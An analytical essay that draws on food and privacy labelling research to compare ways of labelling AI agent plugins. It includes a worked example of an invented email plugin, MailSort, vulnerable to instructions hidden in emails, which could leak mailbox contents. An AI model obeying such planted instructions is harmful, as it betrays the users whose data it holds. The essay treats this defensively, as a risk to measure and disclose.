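*Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases* (Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer trial that supports the summary more clearly. The trial randomly assigned 5,636 American adults to one of six labelling systems in a mock online supermarket. The comparison group saw stars on healthier foods only. A label that rated every food from "poor" to "best" raised the healthiness score of people's baskets by 2.4 points out of 100. A label similar to one the US government had proposed,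 which listed saturated fat, sodium and added sugar as low, medium or high, had no effect.

People generally rated both labels as more helpful, trustworthy and understandable than the stars, so liking the detailed label did not lead them to buy healthier food. The summary's advantage did not depend on people's education, income or skill at reading nutrition information. But participants shopped only once and paid nothing, and the 2.4-point effect could be much smaller in a real shop.

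Detailed labels can fail because people misread them. *A Randomized Intercept Survey Trial* tested traffic-light nutrition labels in an online grocery shop in Bahrain. Only 47.2% of participants interpreted the labels correctly, and the labels did not significantly improve what they bought. *The Potential Effectiveness of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labeling for Improving Population Diets* (Kelly, Ng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 221 articles and concluded that labels that interpret the numbers work better than labels that only print them, but that no one format was consistently best.

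Warnings have the most encouraging results from real markets. Chile has required black "high in" labels since 2016. The Global Food Research Program reports that in the second phase of the law, households bought 20% less sugar and 14% less sodium than researchers would have expected without the law. Chile also restricted advertising to children and banned the regulated foods from schools, so these reductions cannot be attributed to the labels alone. After Peru introduced warnings, companies changed their recipes, and the share of products that needed a warning fell from 82% to 62%.

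A warning also avoids what nutrition researchers call a health halo, where a good overall grade leads people to overlook a remaining problem or eat too much. GHAI, a campaign group that favours warnings, argues in its *Summary Score Evidence Sheet* (2026) that warnings help people spot products high in sugar, salt or fat faster than a summary score does. An A grade for an AI tool could create a similar halo.

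### Labels that sellers fill in

In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave 764 people privacy policies in different formats. People found information faster and more accurately in a standard table than in an ordinary full-length policy, and they enjoyed reading the table more. The table was detailed, but each kind of data and each use of it was always in the same place.

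Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. Both relied on developers to fill in the labels. In January 2021, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post checked about two dozen apps in Apple's store and found that more than a dozen had misleading or false labels. Mozilla's *See No Evil* (2023) compared Google's labels with the privacy policies of 40 popular Android apps and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Mozilla could not always tell whether the label or the policy was wrong, but users who trusted the label had reason to worry in either case.

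Voice assistants had the same problem. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 Amazon Alexa skills that found weak vetting, incomplete disclosure of permissions, and changes developers made after approval. Sellers can also weaken an accurate label. The Global Food Research Program reports that some companies in Israel, which requires red warnings on unhealthy food, turned their packaging red so that the warnings would stand out less.

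A ten-row label from a plugin's own developer may therefore be worth less than a single letter grade from a careful outside tester. It can also be more persuasive, because readers may assume that a developer who gives so much detail has nothing to hide. But outsiders can check specific claims. Fowler could show that an app sent data its developer claimed not to collect. A privacy score of 80 out of 100 would have been harder to prove false.

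### Longer labels for AI

Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about AI labels and also showed them other ways of reporting on a model, including a research paper, a blog post, technical documentation and a model card, which is a standard page of facts about a model. The practitioners liked how much simpler the label was. One said that "for the first entry it is perfect", meaning when deciding which model to try first. But the practitioners misunderstood parts of the label and asked for changes. The researchers conclude that no single label suits everyone and recommend interactive ones that users can adapt.

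The labels included energy use, and the interviewees began to pay more attention to it. A safety label could likewise draw attention to the risks it lists and away from those it omits. A five-dimension profile therefore still depends on someone choosing the right dimensions.

Skill cards apply the idea of a model card to agent skills. NVIDIA calls a skill trustworthy only after it has been scanned, reviewed, signed and documented in a card. ClawHub's review process produces both a one-word verdict and a card. When Koc and colleagues described the process in 2026, ClawHub had proposed signing but not yet introduced it. A digital signature would let users check that a skill's files had not changed since they were signed. Without one, a good card could end up attached to code it doesn't describe.

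Gray Swan's tracker, which reports each hazard separately, shows how long a label can become. In early December 2026 it had 17 benchmarks, nine risk areas and reports on 78 models. The report on GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and the one on Gemini 4 Neon has eight, so a buyer can't compare the two models on everything. The home page shows only three results for each new model, and the three vary. Neon's are chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking, while those for Gemini 4 Hydrogen are reward hacking, sycophancy and dark patterns, so a hurried reader could compare Neon and Hydrogen only on reward hacking. A standard table like the one in the privacy study would keep the same hazards in the same order and mark the missing results.

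### Five labels for one plugin

Suppose a developer wants a plugin to manage a mailbox. An invented plugin called MailSort can read email, draft replies, send them and delete messages. An issuer gives it five equally weighted component scores:

- code security: 92
- privacy: 88
- reliability: 96
- upkeep: 90
- resistance to instructions hidden in emails: 34

MailSort averages 80, and a rival plugin scores 76 on all five measures. MailSort is riskier for this job despite its higher average, because anyone can send the developer an email with hidden instructions. The table shows five ways to label MailSort.

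| Label on MailSort | What a hurried user would probably do | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "80 out of 100" | Install it, because 80 is more than 76 | The 34, and everything about access |
| "80, range 71–89, version 1.4, tested in March" | Look at the 80 and perhaps notice an old date | The 34, and everything about access |
| "D", because a floor rule limits the grade if any component is below 40 | Choose the rival | Which component failed, and whether it matters for this user |
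| Five bars, one for each component | Notice the short bar, average the bars by eye, or skip them all | How much each component matters for this job |
| "Suitable for sorting and drafting if a person sends every reply. Unsuitable for sending or deleting alone." | Look for the line that fits, or stop at "suitable" | An easy comparison with other plugins, and answers for uses not listed |

Adding a range and a date to the score helps mainly careful readers and software. The rival's 76 falls within MailSort's range, so a careful user would see that the four-point lead may mean nothing. A program could use the date to reject any score from an old version of the plugin. But the range covers only measurement error, so users still couldn't tell from it whether the average hides a serious weakness.

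The floor rule protects the hurried user best in this example. It would also deter someone who wanted to use MailSort to sort an archive of their own old notes, where no stranger could plant instructions. The issuer could fix much of this problem by printing the reason for the grade, as Chile does with its warnings. The label could read "D: follows instructions hidden in emails", which adds five words and tells users what to check.

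The five bars keep the most information about the scores, but users have to combine the scores themselves, which most people failed to do with Nutri-Couleurs and Nutri-Repère. Users might do better with an AI plugin, because one of these bars is far shorter than the rest and a developer may study a plugin for longer than a shopper studies a pizza. Colour and order would also matter, and users could easily miss a short bar at the bottom of the list.

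The last label comes closest to the decision the developer has to make. Koc and colleagues argue that whether to trust a skill depends on its stated purpose, the authority it asks for and the setting in which the agent works. A verdict on a stated use takes all three into account, but it requires much more work. Three permissions that can each be on or off make eight combinations, so covering four common uses would take 32 verdicts for one plugin. The agent's other tools also matter. If MailSort can't send email but the same agent can post to websites, hidden instructions could still leak the mailbox's contents.

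This label could work even for people who don't read it if the registry installed MailSort with only the permissions the verdict covers. Sending and deleting would stay off until the user turned them on, and the warning would appear then.

### The case for a summary people use

Defenders of the single number can accept that the profile contains more information and still argue that people would be safer with the number. A label's benefit depends on how many people use it and how often it leads them to the right choice.

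Suppose developers must choose between a sound plugin and a dangerous one, and those who ignore the label choose at random. If a share u use the label, and a share a of those choose the sound plugin, then

share who choose the dangerous plugin = u(1 − a) + (1 − u) / 2

| | One number | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use the label (u) | 80% | 30% |
| Users of the label who choose correctly (a) | 85% | 98% |
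| All developers who choose the dangerous plugin | 22% | 36% |

With these invented figures, the number prevents more harm than the profile, although it is wrong more often. The profile would prevent as much harm only if about 58% of developers used it. The food trials make figures like these plausible. More shoppers noticed Nutri-Score than either of the detailed labels, and in the American trial only the summary label improved baskets overall. *Beyond Nutrient Profiling*, a review of Nutri-Score, credits the label's visual simplicity with helping people decide quickly, although its effects on purchases are modest.

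The argument depends on the number being right most of the time. If only 60% of the people who used it chose the sound plugin, 42% of all developers would end up with the dangerous one, more than would with the profile. In the MailSort example, the wrong plugin has the better number, so the more people use it, the more choose badly. This is less of a problem for food labels because too much salt is bad for most people, while a weakness to hidden instructions may be harmless in one installation and disastrous in another.

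Developers also have more reason than shoppers to read a detailed profile. A shopper may buy 40 items in one trip to the supermarket, but a company may install a plugin once and leave it connected to its email for a year. It is reasonable to spend ten minutes reading that plugin's profile, and a company with a security team can ask someone on the team to do it. However, an employee might install the plugin because of its good grade before the team reads the profile.

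A program that checks plugins can apply a separate cutoff to each of five scores as easily as one cutoff to their average. Even if defenders of single scores are right that people tire of reading detail, issuers have little reason to give programs only the overall score. They could show people a grade and the reason for it, and publish the component scores, dates and permissions in a format that software can read.

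### An experiment for AI tools

A registry could test which label works best by extending the experiment with harmless test skills proposed earlier. It would randomly show each visitor one of the five labels and ask them to choose a skill for a particular job. Some skills would have a high average but one weakness that mattered for the job. Others would have the same weakness but no access that could make it harmful. A single number would probably lead visitors to choose skills from the first group, and a floor rule would probably put them off the second group unnecessarily. Visitors' decisions would be judged against those of security reviewers who had not seen the labels and had decided in advance which choices and permissions were acceptable.

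The main result should be the share of people who install an unsuitable skill or give a skill access that makes it dangerous. The registry should also record how often people reject a suitable skill, because otherwise a label that deterred everyone from installing anything would win. It could ask people about trust afterwards, but their answers should not decide the winner, because the American shoppers very much liked a label that did not improve what they bought.

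All five labels should use the same underlying scores and a similar visual style. The French and American trials changed several features at once, so their results don't show whether people responded to the amount of detail, the colours or the wording. In an experiment with 237 people, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Big picture vs. small details*) separately varied whether a food label gave a summary or individual nutrients and whether it used colour. A registry could vary the number of scores and the use of colour in the same way.

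The experiment would need a second stage with people choosing skills for their own work. Suppose that in the laboratory, 25% of people choose badly with a single number and 8% with a better label, a difference of 17 percentage points. Testing about 70 people per label would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If it shrank in real use as much as the food labels' effects did, it would be one point, and the registry would need about 29,000 people per label for the same chance. A study that size would be too large for a small company, though a large registry might be able to run it.

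The result would depend partly on how many of the test skills have a serious weakness hidden by a good average. If one in 100 does, the single number may well work best because so many people use it, but if one in five does, the profile or the verdict could work better. The registry should therefore first have people review a random sample of its real skills, then include hidden weaknesses in the test at about the rate the reviewers find.
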